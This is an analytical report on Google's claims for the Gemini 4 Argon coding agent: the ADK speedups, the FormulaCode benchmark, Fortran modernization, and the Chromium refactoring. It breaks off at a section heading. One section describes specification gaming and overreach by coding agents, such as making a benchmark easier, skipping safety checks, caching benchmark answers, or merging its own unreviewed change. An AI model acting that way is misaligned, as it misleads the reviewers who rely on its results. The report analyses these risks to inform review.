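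Speeding up a program of this size is hard because a delay often shows up far from its cause. A profiler might show that a program spends half its time copying data, when the cause is code in another file that requests the data too often. Engineers usually work this out themselves and then tell the agent which function to fix and how, but the ADK team gave Argon only the result they wanted.

### The first run

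The first run lasted about two hours. In a one-paragraph prompt, the team told Argon to make ADK "add no noticeable overhead to any agent", whether at startup, in long sessions or in setups with several agents. Overhead here means the time ADK adds to the time the AI model needs to answer. Argon had to add a regression test for each change, without changing the text that the model receives or ADK's public API, meaning the functions and data formats that other people's programs rely on.

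Argon wrote a benchmark script within seven minutes and spent 70 minutes measuring and reading before editing any of ADK's source code. It found two real bottlenecks. ADK was slow to copy sessions, which are its records of conversations, and slow to import the packages it depends on.

The code wasn't ready to ship, though. Argon had attached a custom hook, a piece of code that runs automatically, to ADK's model for authentication data. The hook slightly altered a public JSON schema, a formal description of the fields a record may contain, and a program that strictly enforces the old schema may reject records that follow the new one. Argon's new copying code also mishandled some mocks, the stand-in objects used in tests. Argon ran only 216 tests, or 1.3% of the total, all close to the code it had changed. It also left its benchmark results out of the pull request description, so reviewers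 couldn't see there how much time the changes saved.

Weale and colleagues attribute these faults to Argon's lack of information about how the ADK team reviews code. That explains the missing benchmark results well, since the prompt hadn't requested them, but it is a weaker explanation for the schema, because the prompt included an instruction to keep the public API unchanged. Argon either missed the hook's effect on the schema or didn't treat the schema as part of the API.

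### Written rules and a goal that stays in view

Before the second run, the team put its guidelines into a folder of ADK's code base called .agents/skills. Each skill has a short index that points to longer files, which the agent opens only when it needs them. This saves space in the model's context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at once. One file covers the rule for marking modules as private, and another covers the checks for packages that should load late.

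The team also turned on Antigravity's goal mode, which keeps the agent working until it finishes the task and preserves the goal whenever the harness replaces older text with a summary. The harness does this from time to time because an agent that works all night produces more text than its context window can hold. A summary can easily omit a condition such as "keep the public API unchanged", and the agent would then continue without it.

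The prompt was nearly the same as before, with two sentences added at the end. The additions required a single pull request that ADK's maintainers would approve, with before-and-after measurements. They also prohibited Argon from merging it, so a person had to look at the change before it could enter ADK.

Argon started at 9:11 p.m. and worked for 11 hours without help. It first read 12 guideline files and measured ADK's speed on four workloads: startup, a 200-step conversation, an app in which 20 sub-agents pass tasks to one another, and a 12-node workflow. Three minutes before the end, while checking its changes, it found a bug in a cache it had written for multi-agent apps. It ran all 16,892 tests again and stopped. In its pull request, it proposed six optimizations across 32 files.

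It is good that Argon caught the bug by rereading its own changes. This suggests that ADK's tests had missed it, so there may have been other bugs that neither the tests nor Argon caught.

The second run went better, but it isn't clear which changes helped. This time Argon had the written rules, goal mode, two more sentences of instructions and nine more hours. The added sentences are probably why it reported measurements, and the rules are probably why it followed the team's conventions. The team also ran each setup only once, and an agent can take quite different paths on two attempts at the same task.

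Argon doesn't seem to have found much that the team wanted in the extra hours. Both optimizations that shipped deal with the bottlenecks it had found in the first two hours, and the final version includes parts of the code from the first run. The overnight run probably helped mainly by turning a promising draft into something reviewers could accept, which can easily be the longer part of the job. According to Weale and colleagues, Argon traced callers, mocks and shared references across 40 files to avoid breaking existing apps, which a profiler can't do.

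### Filtering the history before copying it

ADK stores a conversation as a list of events. Google's documentation defines an event as an immutable record of one point in an agent's run, such as a user's message, a request to use a tool, the tool's result or the agent's reply. A single question can add four events to the list if the agent has to look something up.

An ADK agent loads this history at the start of every step. The first of the two shipped changes is to ADK's in-memory session service, which keeps conversations in the computer's working memory. The service gives each caller a copy of the history so that the caller can't accidentally change the stored original. It makes a deep copy, which duplicates the list of events and every object inside each event.

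Before the change, the service copied the entire history and then removed the events the caller hadn't requested. A caller who wanted the last 10 of 600 events had to wait for the service to copy all 600. The service copied every event even when the caller requested a list of sessions without their events. Argon reversed the order, so the service now selects the requested events first and copies only those.

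Argon also wrote a faster routine for copying sessions and events. ADK had used the general one from Pydantic, a Python library for defining and checking data. Such routines are easy to get wrong. If two objects refer to each other, a simple copier loops forever. If two objects share a dictionary, a simple copier gives each copy its own dictionary, so updating one no longer updates the other. Argon's routine handles both cases, as well as the mocks that had caused trouble in the first run.

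Weale and colleagues measured ADK's overhead before its first request to the model, in sessions that already had 50 or 150 turns. It fell by about 40% at both lengths. Suppose that ADK used to need 2 milliseconds for each turn in the history (an invented figure) and that it loads the history once per turn.

| | 50 turns | 150 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Time to load the history once, before the change | 100 ms | 300 ms |
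| Time to load the history once, after the change | 60 ms | 180 ms |
| Time saved on that load | 40 ms | 120 ms |
| Time spent loading over the whole session, before | 2.6 s | 22.7 s |
| Time spent loading over the whole session, after | 1.5 s | 13.6 s |

The change cuts load time by 40%, so a 150-turn session saves three times as much on each load as a 50-turn session. But load time still grows in proportion to the number of turns. If a load used to take 2*n* milliseconds after *n* turns, it now takes 1.2*n*. The total for a session still grows roughly with the square of its length, because each new turn loads a longer history. The change therefore postpones the slowdown, and a session now reaches the old 50-turn delay of 100 milliseconds at about 83 turns.

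The faster copying routine probably produced most of the measured gain. The gain was 40% at both 50 and 150 turns, as we should expect if ADK still copies most of the history but makes each copy faster. By contrast, if the benchmark had requested only the last 10 turns, filtering first would have cut the copying by 80% at 50 turns and by 93% at 150. Filtering helps callers who want only a few events, or none.

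ADK could avoid almost all of the growth by giving callers the original events instead of copies. But some existing programs may alter events, even though they are documented as immutable, and would then corrupt the stored history. Because the instructions were not to change how ADK behaves for its users, making the copying more efficient was the more cautious choice.

Many users will notice an improvement smaller than 40%. The in-memory service is mainly for development, testing and short-lived sessions, because it loses its data when the program stops. An app that keeps its conversations in a database may gain less. The 40% also excludes the time the model takes to reply. If the model in the invented example above takes three seconds to reply, saving 120 milliseconds at turn 150 would shorten the wait by less than 4%.

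### Loading heavy packages only when an agent needs them

The second shipped change makes ADK load some packages only when an agent first needs them. Importing ADK into a Python program used to load modules for live audio and video, for web servers and for OpenTelemetry, a system that records what a program does, even if the agent only handled text. The change works like the invented case of the slow table in the account of Google's code review.

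InfoQ's *Google Optimizes Agent Development Kit's 200K-line Python Codebase Overnight* (2026) reports a 21% cut in the time taken by cold imports, in which Python has to load everything afresh. That would bring a two-second import down to about 1.6 seconds. The difference is negligible for a server that starts once a week, but more useful to a developer who restarts a program a hundred times a day, or to a cloud service that starts a new copy whenever a request arrives.

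Only agents that never use audio get the full saving. An agent that uses live audio still has to load the audio modules later, which may slow its first audio request. A missing or broken package can also go unnoticed until then, whereas before it would have stopped the program at startup.

Outsiders can check both results by installing ADK as it was just before and just after the change, then timing the import in a fresh process and the loading of sessions with 50 and 150 turns. They would need to repeat each measurement several times because other programs on the same computer affect it. This would confirm the speedup but would not show how much of the work Argon did.

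### Why reviewers accepted only two of six

The prompt called for a pull request that the maintainers would approve, and they approved a third of it. Argon had run every test before it stopped, so the tests evidently didn't cover everything the maintainers cared about.

The multi-agent cache was probably one of the four rejected optimizations, since neither of the shipped changes includes one. A cache stores earlier results so that the program doesn't have to recompute them, and those results become wrong if the underlying information changes and the program doesn't update them. Suppose an app gives one of its 20 sub-agents a new tool halfway through a session. If ADK has cached the old list of tools, the sub-agent continues without the new one, and no test fails unless somebody wrote one for this case. A reviewer could reasonably reject such a cache even if it made the app faster, especially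 after its author had found a bug in it three minutes before finishing.

Every optimization also adds code that maintainers have to understand and repair for years. An agent told to remove overhead has little reason to leave a small delay alone, but a maintainer often has a reason to. According to Weale and colleagues, the two shipped changes solved ADK's core bottlenecks "cleanly". The other four probably saved less time, made the code more complicated, or both.

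The team had told Argon to put everything into one pull request, although Google's own guide recommends small changes, and this probably made the review harder. With six pull requests, the reviewers could have accepted two and closed four. Instead, somebody had to pick the good parts out of a change to 32 files, and the final version also has code from the first run. The 11 unattended hours don't include this work or the time the team spent writing its guidelines, though the guidelines will be useful again.

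Still, the arrangement worked well. Reviewers could easily reject two-thirds of the proposals because Argon had left the pull request unmerged. If it had been free to merge its own work, ADK's users would have received four changes that the maintainers didn't want. This is a reason to have a person review changes from an unattended run before they are merged, even when the code base has nearly 17,000 tests.

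### How agents compare with experts on FormulaCode

A benchmark is a better guide than a single published success to how often agents do well at this kind of work. In *FORMULACODE*, Sehgal, Hou and colleagues (2026) built one from real performance problems. They started with 105,074 accepted pull requests from 766 public code bases. They kept those that referred to a reported issue and were mainly about performance, then discarded any they couldn't rebuild or whose speedup wasn't statistically significant. This left 957 tasks from 70 scientific Python projects, including Pandas and SciPy.

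For each task, an agent receives the code as it was before the fix and a description of the problem. It can edit any file. The benchmark then runs an average of about 265 workloads, which the project's own developers wrote to measure time or memory. For each workload, the speedup is the old measurement divided by the new one, so anything above 1 is an improvement. If the agent's code fails a correctness test, the speedup counts as 1, as if the agent had changed nothing. The overall speedup is the geometric mean of all *n* workloads:

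speedup = (*s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

Any particular fix has little effect on most workloads, so even excellent work gets a modest score. A fix that made 10 of 265 workloads ten times as fast and did not change the others would score about 1.09. The 40% cut in ADK's session preparation is not comparable with these scores because it describes a workload that the change was meant to improve.

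Sehgal and colleagues also calculated an advantage, which compares the agent's speedup on each workload with that of the expert who originally fixed the problem. An advantage of zero means the agent did as well as the expert. To save computing power, they tested agents on a 108-task subset of the benchmark, whose unit tests they had checked by hand. They combined four models with two harnesses, OpenHands and Terminus 2.

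| Harness | Model | Speedup | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | None | 1.104 | 0 |
| OpenHands | Claude 4.0 Sonnet | 1.054 | −0.011 |
| OpenHands | GPT-5 | 1.083 | −0.021 |
| OpenHands | Qwen 3 Coder | 1.035 | −0.030 |
| Terminus 2 | Claude 4.0 Sonnet | 1.099 | −0.041 |
| Terminus 2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.096 | −0.043 |
| Terminus 2 | Qwen 3 Coder | 1.068 | −0.045 |
| Terminus 2 | GPT-5 | 1.059 | −0.050 |

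Every combination made the code faster on average but did worse than the experts. Claude in Terminus 2 nearly matched the experts' overall speedup, but its advantage is clearly negative. Sehgal and colleagues explain that a few big gains on easy tasks can push up the overall speedup. Experts usually gain a lot on those tasks too, so these gains affect the advantage less.

The harness seems to have mattered more than the model. All three models had a better advantage in OpenHands than any model had in Terminus 2, and Claude's shortfall was almost four times as large in Terminus 2 as in OpenHands. This is another reason not to credit Argon alone for its work in Antigravity, where it had goal mode on and access to the team's rules.

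All four models are from 2025, and Argon would probably score much higher, but the kinds of mistakes they made may persist. Sehgal and colleagues found that agents were better at improving single functions than at making changes across a whole code base. The agents did well with some techniques, such as running work in parallel or in batches, and badly with others, such as replacing a loop with one operation on a whole array. They were also worse than experts at trade-offs that make one workload faster and another slower. On ADK, Argon found problems that ran across files, which is some evidence of progress on changes across a whole code base. Its four rejected proposals may mean that it still has trouble with trade-offs, at least those between speed and simplicity.

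The comparison also slightly favors the experts. A task enters FormulaCode only if a person has already found a fix that works, so the benchmark leaves out problems on which experts gave up. On the other hand, the agents are given the workloads and the information that an improvement exists, whereas Argon had to write its own benchmark and decide which delays were worth addressing.

Unlike the ADK team's review, FormulaCode gives full credit to any change that passes the tests and runs faster, however hard the code is to maintain. If all six of Argon's optimizations passed ADK's tests and saved some time, such a benchmark would count them all as successes. Agents' scores on these benchmarks therefore probably overstate how much of their work a maintainer would accept.

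### Shortcuts when nobody is watching

Google's 2% figure for Argon's shortcut attempts on coding benchmarks comes from *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which Google published on the day of the release. Google's safety report from that month has a section on "specification gaming, cheating and overreach". Specification gaming means meeting the literal terms of a task while missing its purpose, and overreach means going beyond what the user has allowed. It would have been overreach if Argon had merged its own pull request after the team told it not to.

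An agent asked to speed up code can cheat in many ways. It could make its benchmark easier between the first measurement and the second, skip a slow safety check, or store the answers to the exact requests that the benchmark makes. Storing the answers would make the benchmark run much faster without helping users. On ADK, Argon wrote both the benchmark and the new regression tests, so it partly set the standard for its own work. There is no sign that it cheated, and two of its optimizations passed review. But a reviewer in this position should check the benchmark and the tests before the code, and should repeat the measurements.

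An engineer who works alongside an agent can stop a shortcut within minutes. In an overnight run, the agent may spend hours building on it, and by morning the shortcut is somewhere in a change to 32 files. The 2% rate is per benchmark task, so the risk per night depends on how many tasks an 11-hour run resembles. If it is like one task, about one night in fifty would include an attempt. If it is like 50 tasks, each with an independent 2% chance, the chance of at least one attempt in a night is 64%. The second comparison may be closer because benchmark tasks are mostly much shorter than 11 hours, though the attempts are unlikely to be fully independent. A low rate still helps, since at 10% per task the chance over 50 tasks would be more than 99%.

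### A faster Gemma on vLLM

Google's launch post also credits Argon with making the small Gemma 4 E2B model run 2.85 times as fast from end to end on vLLM, a program for serving language models to many users at once. This result is harder to judge than the work on ADK, because a change that nearly triples the speed for one combination of chip, prompt length and number of simultaneous users may do little for another. A large speedup is also easier to achieve on a model that nobody has yet tuned for vLLM than on one that engineers have worked on for months. A language model can easily be made faster by making it slightly worse, for example by rounding its numbers more coarsely, so anyone who repeats the test should compare the model's answers before and after as well as its speed.

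## Reworking old code: Fortran science programs and Chromium

ADK has about one test for every 12 lines of code, so the tests could quickly reveal when Argon had broken something. Many old scientific programs have hardly any tests. A lot of them are in Fortran, a language IBM released in 1957 for numerical calculations.

### Why so much science still runs on Fortran

Speed is one reason. A compiler turns a program's source code into machine instructions. If a Fortran subroutine receives two arrays (tables of numbers) and changes one of them, the compiler may assume that they don't overlap in memory. It can then produce instructions that process several numbers at once without checking whether each result has altered the next input. A C++ compiler usually can't assume this, which can make the program slower.

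Trust matters at least as much, because researchers who have compared a reactor or climate program with measurements for 30 years know where it is accurate and where it isn't. A rewrite starts without that record, even if the new code is much cleaner. *From Legacy to Portable* (Gupta, Kamalakkannan and colleagues, 2025) still describes Fortran as foundational to many scientific applications at national laboratories and universities.

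Fewer and fewer people can change these programs. One participant in *Scientists are using artificial intelligence and large language models*, a discussion on the Fortran community's forum, says that young programmers don't know the language. Modern supercomputers also get much of their computing power from graphics processors (GPUs), which do thousands of simple calculations at once, while most old Fortran was written for ordinary processors. In *Structuring agentic AI for HPC code modernization*, Marinov and Sfiligoi (2026) list making programs run in parallel and moving them off poorly supported software among the most time-consuming jobs in research software engineering.

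### What "modernizing" could mean

Google's claim that Argon modernized old Fortran programs is the vaguest of its coding claims, because the word "modernize" covers at least four different jobs:

- wrapping the old code so that a newer program, often in Python, can call it
- rewriting it in a recent version of Fortran
- translating it into another language, such as C++
- restructuring it to run faster or on a GPU

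The first job can leave every formula unchanged, while the third replaces every line. Even programmers who know Fortran well disagree about how much of this work is necessary. The same forum participant argues that Fortran 77, the 1977 version of the language, runs badly on modern computers, but that programmers can convert it to modern Fortran without problems, as Los Alamos National Laboratory did with many of its programs.

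The closest thing to a public example is xTB, the quantum chemistry package in Google's list, because its code is mostly Fortran. Google reported a speedup for xTB but did not report translating it. xTB also isn't a typical case of an old program that people are afraid to change, because it became open source only in 2019 and its developers still maintain it.

### Modernizing a program step by step

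An engineer should start by running the old program on a range of inputs, including extreme ones, and saving the results along with some intermediate values. If she saves only the final results and the reworked program later gets one wrong, she will have to search the whole program for the cause.

Mistral's *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents* (2026) describes how the French AI company moved 40,000 lines of Fortran 77 to C++ for a European energy operator. The program simulates the physics of an underground reservoir, and it had no tests and no central documentation. Mistral's team built a parity harness, which compares the numerical results of the old and new versions. The paper is a vendor's success story, like Google's, but the method is sound and doesn't depend on which model translates the code.

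The engineer next needs to map the program, working out for each routine which other routines call it and which data it reads and changes. Agents are useful for this tedious work because they can read tens of thousands of lines of code. Mistral had its agents document the code and recommends organizing this documentation before translating.

She can then replace one part at a time. Fortran and C++ routines can call each other, so the program can keep running with one new routine and a hundred old ones. If the results change, the new routine is the most likely cause. An agent that translates everything at once may finish sooner, but it is then harder to tell which routine changed the results.

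After each replacement, the engineer compares the new results with the recorded ones. They will rarely agree to the last digit, so she sets a tolerance, often of this form:

|new − old| ≤ *a* + *r* × |old|

Here *r* is the permitted relative difference and *a* is a small absolute allowance for values near zero, where a relative difference means little. With *r* at one billionth, a pressure of 250 bar may differ by 0.00000025 bar. To choose *r*, she can compile the old program with several different settings and see how much its results vary. In a chaotic simulation, such as a weather model, tiny differences grow until two correct versions predict different storms, so she has to compare the first few steps, or averages over many runs.

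Speed comes last, because a fast program with wrong results is useless. She should time both versions on the same machine, with the same inputs and with compiler optimizations on. Leaving optimizations off for the old version would exaggerate the speedup.

Argon went through a similar cycle with the video decoder libgav1, but correctness was easier to test. The video format defines exactly which pixels a decoder must produce, so the test needs no tolerance. According to Huang, Argon ran several rounds of performance experiments guided by the compiler's output, and its final Rust version produced the same video as the old code. That version replaced 32,000 lines of SIMD code, which uses special instructions to process several numbers at once and usually needs a separate version for each processor family.

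### Mistakes that produce plausible numbers

A translated program that runs normally but prints a believable wrong number is much worse than one that doesn't compile, because the programmer notices a compile failure immediately.

Arrays are a common cause. Fortran normally counts their elements from 1, and C++ counts from 0. If a translator changes the indexes but not the limits of a loop, the new program may skip the first element or read past the end. Fortran also stores a table column by column, while a standard C++ array is stored row by row. For a table with two rows and three columns, the order in memory is:

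| Position in memory | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fortran | row 1, column 1 | row 2, column 1 | row 1, column 2 | row 2, column 2 | row 1, column 3 | row 2, column 3 |
| C++ | row 1, column 1 | row 1, column 2 | row 1, column 3 | row 2, column 1 | row 2, column 2 | row 2, column 3 |

Suppose a new C++ routine receives this table from the old Fortran code and looks up row 2, column 1. It reads position 4, where Fortran stored row 2, column 2. Tests that use only symmetric tables won't catch this mistake, because swapping the rows and columns of a symmetric table changes nothing. Storage order also affects speed. Looping down the columns is efficient in Fortran, but a C++ version that keeps the same loop order will jump around in memory.

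Shared global variables are harder to follow. Old Fortran programs often keep them in common blocks, areas of memory that many routines use. Fortran matches these variables by position, not name. If one routine declares `COMMON /STATE/ P, T` and another declares `COMMON /STATE/ T, P`, the second routine's `T` is the first one's `P`. This is legal, and it may be an old mistake or deliberate. A translator that matches the variables by name will silently swap pressure and temperature in one of the routines.

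Another programmer in *Scientists are using artificial intelligence and large language models* had trouble with common blocks when using Anthropic's Claude just to wrap a 1982 program for use from Python. Claude followed the dependencies among dozens of common variables very well but struggled with the rules for declaring them. The programmer succeeded on about the fifth try, after frequent corrections.

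Some variables also keep their values between calls when a Fortran programmer might not expect it. The declaration `INTEGER :: N = 0` inside a routine sets `N` to zero only once, at the start of the program, while the similar-looking `int n = 0;` in C++ resets it on every call. If the routine adds 1 to the variable each time it runs, the value after three calls is 3 in Fortran and 1 in C++.

In Fortran, variables whose names begin with the letters I to N hold whole numbers unless the programmer declares otherwise, so `MASS = 2.7` stores 2. A translator that stores 2.7 instead changes the program's results. That change may be right, but a scientist then has to decide whether 30 years of published results used the wrong mass.

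Some tools apply fixed rules to these problems and use a language model only where it helps. fortranspire's *Fortran patterns & transformation rules* describes one that first analyzes the code's structure with conventional software. It then replaces common blocks, and variables that keep their values between calls, with explicit lists of inputs, and requires a declared type for every variable. This seems like a good division of labor because a correct rule works every time, while a language model may occasionally make a mistake.

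Rounding can change a program's results even when the translation is perfect. Standard double-precision numbers have about 16 significant digits. A program that adds 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracts 10¹⁶ gets 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, but it gets 1 if it subtracts first. Splitting a long sum among many processors to make a program faster changes the order of the additions, which often changes the last few digits of the result.

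The new program can also fail the comparison because it is more accurate than the old one. In Fortran, the constant `0.1` is normally single precision, even if the program stores it in a double-precision variable, where it becomes about 0.1000000015. The same constant in C++ is double precision. The two programs then differ in the ninth significant digit, and a test with a tolerance of one part in ten billion will reject the C++ version. If the engineer then loosens the tolerance to 1%, the test will accept a program in which somebody typed 3.14 for π, an error of only 0.05%.

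### How well language models translate Fortran

The answer depends heavily on what counts as success. In *LLM-Assisted Translation of Legacy FORTRAN Codes to C++*, a 2025 study of open-weight models, Ranasinghe, Jones and colleagues measured whether the C++ compiled, how closely it resembled a human translation and how closely its output matched the Fortran program's. A program with a swapped common block compiles and looks almost exactly like a good translation, but its output can be wrong. Scientists care mainly about the output, and even a match proves little if the test inputs never reach the faulty code.

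Agents improve on a single translation attempt because they can compile the code, read the errors and try again. Gupta and colleagues used separate agents to translate, check, run, debug and optimize code. The agents turned Fortran kernels, the short pieces of code that do the heaviest calculations, into C++ for Kokkos, a library that lets one program run on GPUs from several manufacturers. With OpenAI's GPT-5 and o4-mini-high, the process cost a few dollars and produced code that ran faster than the Fortran originals. It often failed to produce working code with the open model Llama 4 Maverick.

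All of these models are well behind Argon, so the failures of the weaker ones don't matter much now. The limitation to kernels matters more. A kernel has clear inputs and outputs and perhaps a few hundred lines, while an old simulator has hundreds of routines that share data. If a model translates each routine correctly 98% of the time and its mistakes are independent, a program of 200 routines will have four faulty ones on average, and the chance that all 200 are right is less than 2%. An excellent success rate on kernels could therefore mean weeks of debugging for a whole program. Testing after each replacement helps a lot, because the engineer can then look for each fault in a small part of the program.

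### xTB and the limits of a speedup

xTB comes from the research group of the chemist Stefan Grimme at the University of Bonn. It estimates the energies and shapes of molecules with extended tight binding, an approximate form of quantum mechanics. Chemists often use it to sort through thousands of candidate molecules before they study the most promising ones with slower, more accurate methods.

Google reported that Argon made the xTB package 2.3 times as fast. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* doesn't specify which part of the code Argon changed, which hardware and molecules Google used, or where to find the faster version. Anyone can download the ordinary version, but it provides only the baseline for measuring the speedup.

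The number still puts some limits on what Argon must have done. Since a 2.3-fold speedup removes about 57% of the running time, the parts it improved must have taken up at least that much to begin with. This follows from Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967. If a part of the program takes up a share *p* of the running time, and that part becomes *s* times as fast, then

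overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

The unchanged part still takes its full time, 1 − *p*, however fast the changed part becomes. The table shows how much faster the changed part would have to be for xTB as a whole to run 2.3 times as fast.

| Changed part's share of the old running time | Speedup that part needs | Overall limit if that part took no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 57% | About 119 times | 2.3 times |
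| 60% | 17 times | 2.5 times |
| 70% | 5.2 times | 3.3 times |
| 80% | 3.4 times | 5 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times |
| 100% | 2.3 times | None |

One part of the program could run 119 times faster if the old code did something very wasteful or if the new code uses a GPU. More likely, Argon made a large share of the program moderately faster, for instance by making better use of several processor cores. If Google compared a GPU with an ordinary processor, some of the speedup would come from the hardware.

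The measured speedup could depend heavily on the choice of molecule. To calculate a molecule's energy, xTB starts with an estimate of how the electrons are distributed, solves a matrix problem to improve it, and repeats this until the answer settles. The time for the matrix problem grows roughly with the cube of the molecule's size, faster than the time for several other steps, so it takes up a larger share of the calculation for large molecules. If Argon made that step 5.2 times as fast and changed nothing else, the calculation would run 1.3 times as fast for a small molecule where the step takes 30% of the time, and 3.7 times as fast for a large one where it takes 90%. Google could get an overall speedup of 2.3 times by picking a molecule in between or by averaging over a set.

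It would also be easy to cheat by repeating the calculation fewer times or using less precise numbers, and most energies would still look reasonable. A fair test would compare the energies and the forces on the atoms for a few hundred varied molecules, including some for which the calculation needs many repetitions to converge.

If the gain holds up, a chemist who used to screen 10,000 molecules a day could screen 23,000. If xTB takes only 5% of a project's computing time and slower methods take the rest, Amdahl's law applies again, and the project finishes less than 3% sooner.

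### Google's earlier code migrations

Before Argon, Google published detailed results on changing old code, which give some idea of what to expect. In *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (2025), Ziftci, Nikolov and colleagues describe replacing 32-bit ID numbers with 64-bit ones. A signed 32-bit number can't go above 2,147,483,647, and a growing system may eventually need more IDs than that. An ID passes through many files under different names, so finding every place that needs an edit is a large part of the work.

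Their tool found the places likely to need edits, had a language model propose the edits, and checked the result before developers reviewed it. Over twelve months, three developers carried out 39 of these migrations, with 595 submitted changes and 93,574 edits. The model generated 74% of the changes and 69% of the edits. The three developers estimated that the whole job took half as long as earlier manual migrations, but METR's trials are a good reason to be wary of such estimates.

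A second paper from the same year, *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* by Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues, describes how Google updated old tests to a newer version of JUnit, a testing library. Google converted more than 5,000 files in three months and kept about 87% of the AI-generated code without further changes. In the project to make Google's programs run on a second kind of processor, where the problems were more varied, Ranganathan and Dobson reported that an early agent repaired failing tests only 30% of the time.

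The two high rates come from jobs in which thousands of edits are alike and a compiler or test catches most mistakes. A physics program without tests has neither advantage, so we probably can't infer much from these rates about Argon's work on Fortran. They are more useful for judging the Chromium project, since its engineers also had tests, reviewers and many repetitive edits. Google claims to have saved considerably more than half the time on that project, if "months" and "weeks" have their usual meanings.

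### Separating page handling in Chromium

Chromium has about 40 million lines of code, and roughly 6 million of them are in what Google calls a legacy folder. Google's Chrome team used Argon to separate the core code for handling web pages from this folder. The summary of the launch post doesn't name the folder, but the best candidate is probably chrome/browser, which contains much of the code for Chrome's tabs and windows.

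This work restructured the code without changing its language. For example, the code for a web page might call the code for its window to find out which tab it is in, while the window code calls the page code to get its title. Engineers then can't build, test or reuse either part without the other. They can remove this circular dependency by defining an interface, a short list of functions that the page code may call to get information about its surroundings. Tabs, side panels and floating windows each implement those functions in their own way, so the page code no longer has to mention any of them. Defining the interface takes some thought. Someone then has to find and change every place where the old code accesses a window directly, which is tedious work that suits an agent well.

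Google said the new structure will let a live page move between tabs, side panels and floating windows without reloading, and that this eliminates a category of crashes. The summary doesn't identify the category, but one likely kind occurs when a page keeps the memory address of its window after the window has closed. If the program later uses that address, it may read unrelated data and crash.

News coverage made the claim sound bigger. The headline of Cubbins (2026), *Google used Gemini 4 Argon to eliminate an entire category of Chrome crashes*, treats the crashes as already gone one day after the release, while the article's summary puts the movable pages in the future. The article also describes Argon as untangling 6 million lines of code, but that is the size of the whole folder, and separating something from a folder doesn't require rewriting everything in it. If page handling touches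 the folder in 3,000 places (an invented number), the job is about 3,000 edits plus any further changes those edits require.

"Months of work in weeks" also covers a wide range of speedups. Doing two months of work in seven weeks would save about a fifth of the time, while doing eleven months of work in two weeks would be 24 times as fast. Google could measure the weeks, but the months are an estimate of how long the work would have taken without Argon. It is unclear whether they refer to calendar time or engineers' working hours. If five engineers finished in three weeks what one engineer would have done in four months, they saved a lot of calendar time but almost no labor.

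Outsiders can check part of this claim in Chromium's public source tree, where each accepted change has a date, an author and a description. The tree even includes a file called .geminiignore, which lists files that Google's AI coding tools should skip. Someone who found the relevant changes could see:

- how many weeks passed between the first and the last of them
- how many lines they altered
- how often the page-handling code referred to the folder before and after
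- how many of them engineers later rolled back or repaired

The commit history wouldn't reliably show which lines Argon wrote, because engineers can submit an agent's code under their own names. It also can't show how long the work would have taken by hand. Google's crash reports would show whether a category of crashes disappeared, but they are mostly private. Users can test the movable pages once the feature reaches them, for example by starting a video in a tab, moving the page to a side panel and seeing whether the video keeps playing.

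## YouTube's comment servers and Wing's drone simulator

Two other projects that Google named when it released Argon have no public code or data, unlike Chromium, whose commit history is public. Google said that its engineers had used the model to tune the servers behind YouTube's comments and to review the drone simulator of Wing, a delivery company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. In its September announcement, Google also mentioned work on memory in its data centers.

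Very little else has come out about these projects. *Gemini 4 Argon reaches Gemini app Pro and Ultra subscribers* (Riley, 2026) covers app features, prices and an offer of free access for up to 10,000 scientists. InternetUA's *Від квантових алгоритмів до термоядерного синтезу* (2026) retells Google's examples, from quantum computing to genetics, but neither article mentions YouTube or Wing. Huang covers the September announcement but doesn't mention the memory work. None of these accounts gives a speedup for the comment servers, the amount of memory saved or the number of errors in the simulator.

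### How engineers tune a server

When a viewer scrolls down to the comments under a video, the page sends a request to a server, which finds the comments, looks up the commenters' names and the number of likes, puts everything in order and sends it back. Engineers who want to speed this up normally start by measuring the load (how many requests arrive and how busy the servers are) and the delay before each reply.

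Load affects delay because requests have to wait when a server is busy. In the simplest textbook model, where requests arrive at random and form one queue per server, the average reply time is

work per request / (1 − share of time the server is busy)

The table applies this to an invented group of servers that receives the same number of requests throughout.

| | Work per request | Servers | Share of time busy | Average reply time |
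|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 10 ms | 100 | 80% | 50 ms |
| After, with all servers kept | 8 ms | 100 | 64% | 22 ms |
| After, with a fifth of the servers removed | 8 ms | 80 | 80% | 40 ms |

The last two rows use the same new code. Google could truthfully report its effect as 20% less work, 56% less delay or 20% fewer servers, depending on which number it preferred and how it used the savings.

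Next, the engineers run a profiler to find the costly step, which is often outside the program they set out to improve. Kanev and colleagues profiled Google's data centers in 2015 and found that nearly 30% of processor time went to tasks that most programs share, such as allocating memory, compressing data and packing it for the network. A comment server could therefore spend much of its time in a library that hundreds of other programs also use. Changing that library might save far more processor time than changing the comment code, but a mistake could also break those other programs.

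The engineers, or an agent working for them, then change the code or a setting, such as how much memory a server may use to cache recently requested comments. In another invented case, a server answers 90% of requests from its cache in 2 ms and gets the rest from a database in 50 ms, for an average of 6.8 ms. A larger cache that covers 95% of requests cuts the average by 35%, to 4.4 ms. But one request in 20 still takes 50 ms, compared with one in 10 before.

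Automated tests can't imitate everything that viewers do, so the new version first gets a small share of real traffic. The engineers compare its servers with servers running the old version during the same hours, because traffic varies through the day. They should also restart both groups at the same time, because a newly started server has an empty cache and would look worse than one that has been running for a week, even if the change is good.

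Suppose the service handles 100,000 requests a second (again, an invented number) and 1% of them go to the new version for an hour. The new version would then handle 3.6 million requests. A fault that affects one request in a million would show up three or four times on average, though there is a 3% chance that it wouldn't show up at all.

If the results are good, the engineers extend the new version to perhaps 10% of the traffic, then half, then all of it, and keep the old version ready for a rollback. They can't speed this up much, because some faults depend on how long a server has been running rather than how much traffic it handles. A server that wastes 1 megabyte of memory a minute takes about a week to use up 10 spare gigabytes.

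An agent is well suited to reading profiles and trying changes because each attempt produces a measurement within minutes. Outsiders don't know whether Argon did all of this work for the comment servers or only suggested a change that engineers then tested and extended.

### Why rare slow replies matter

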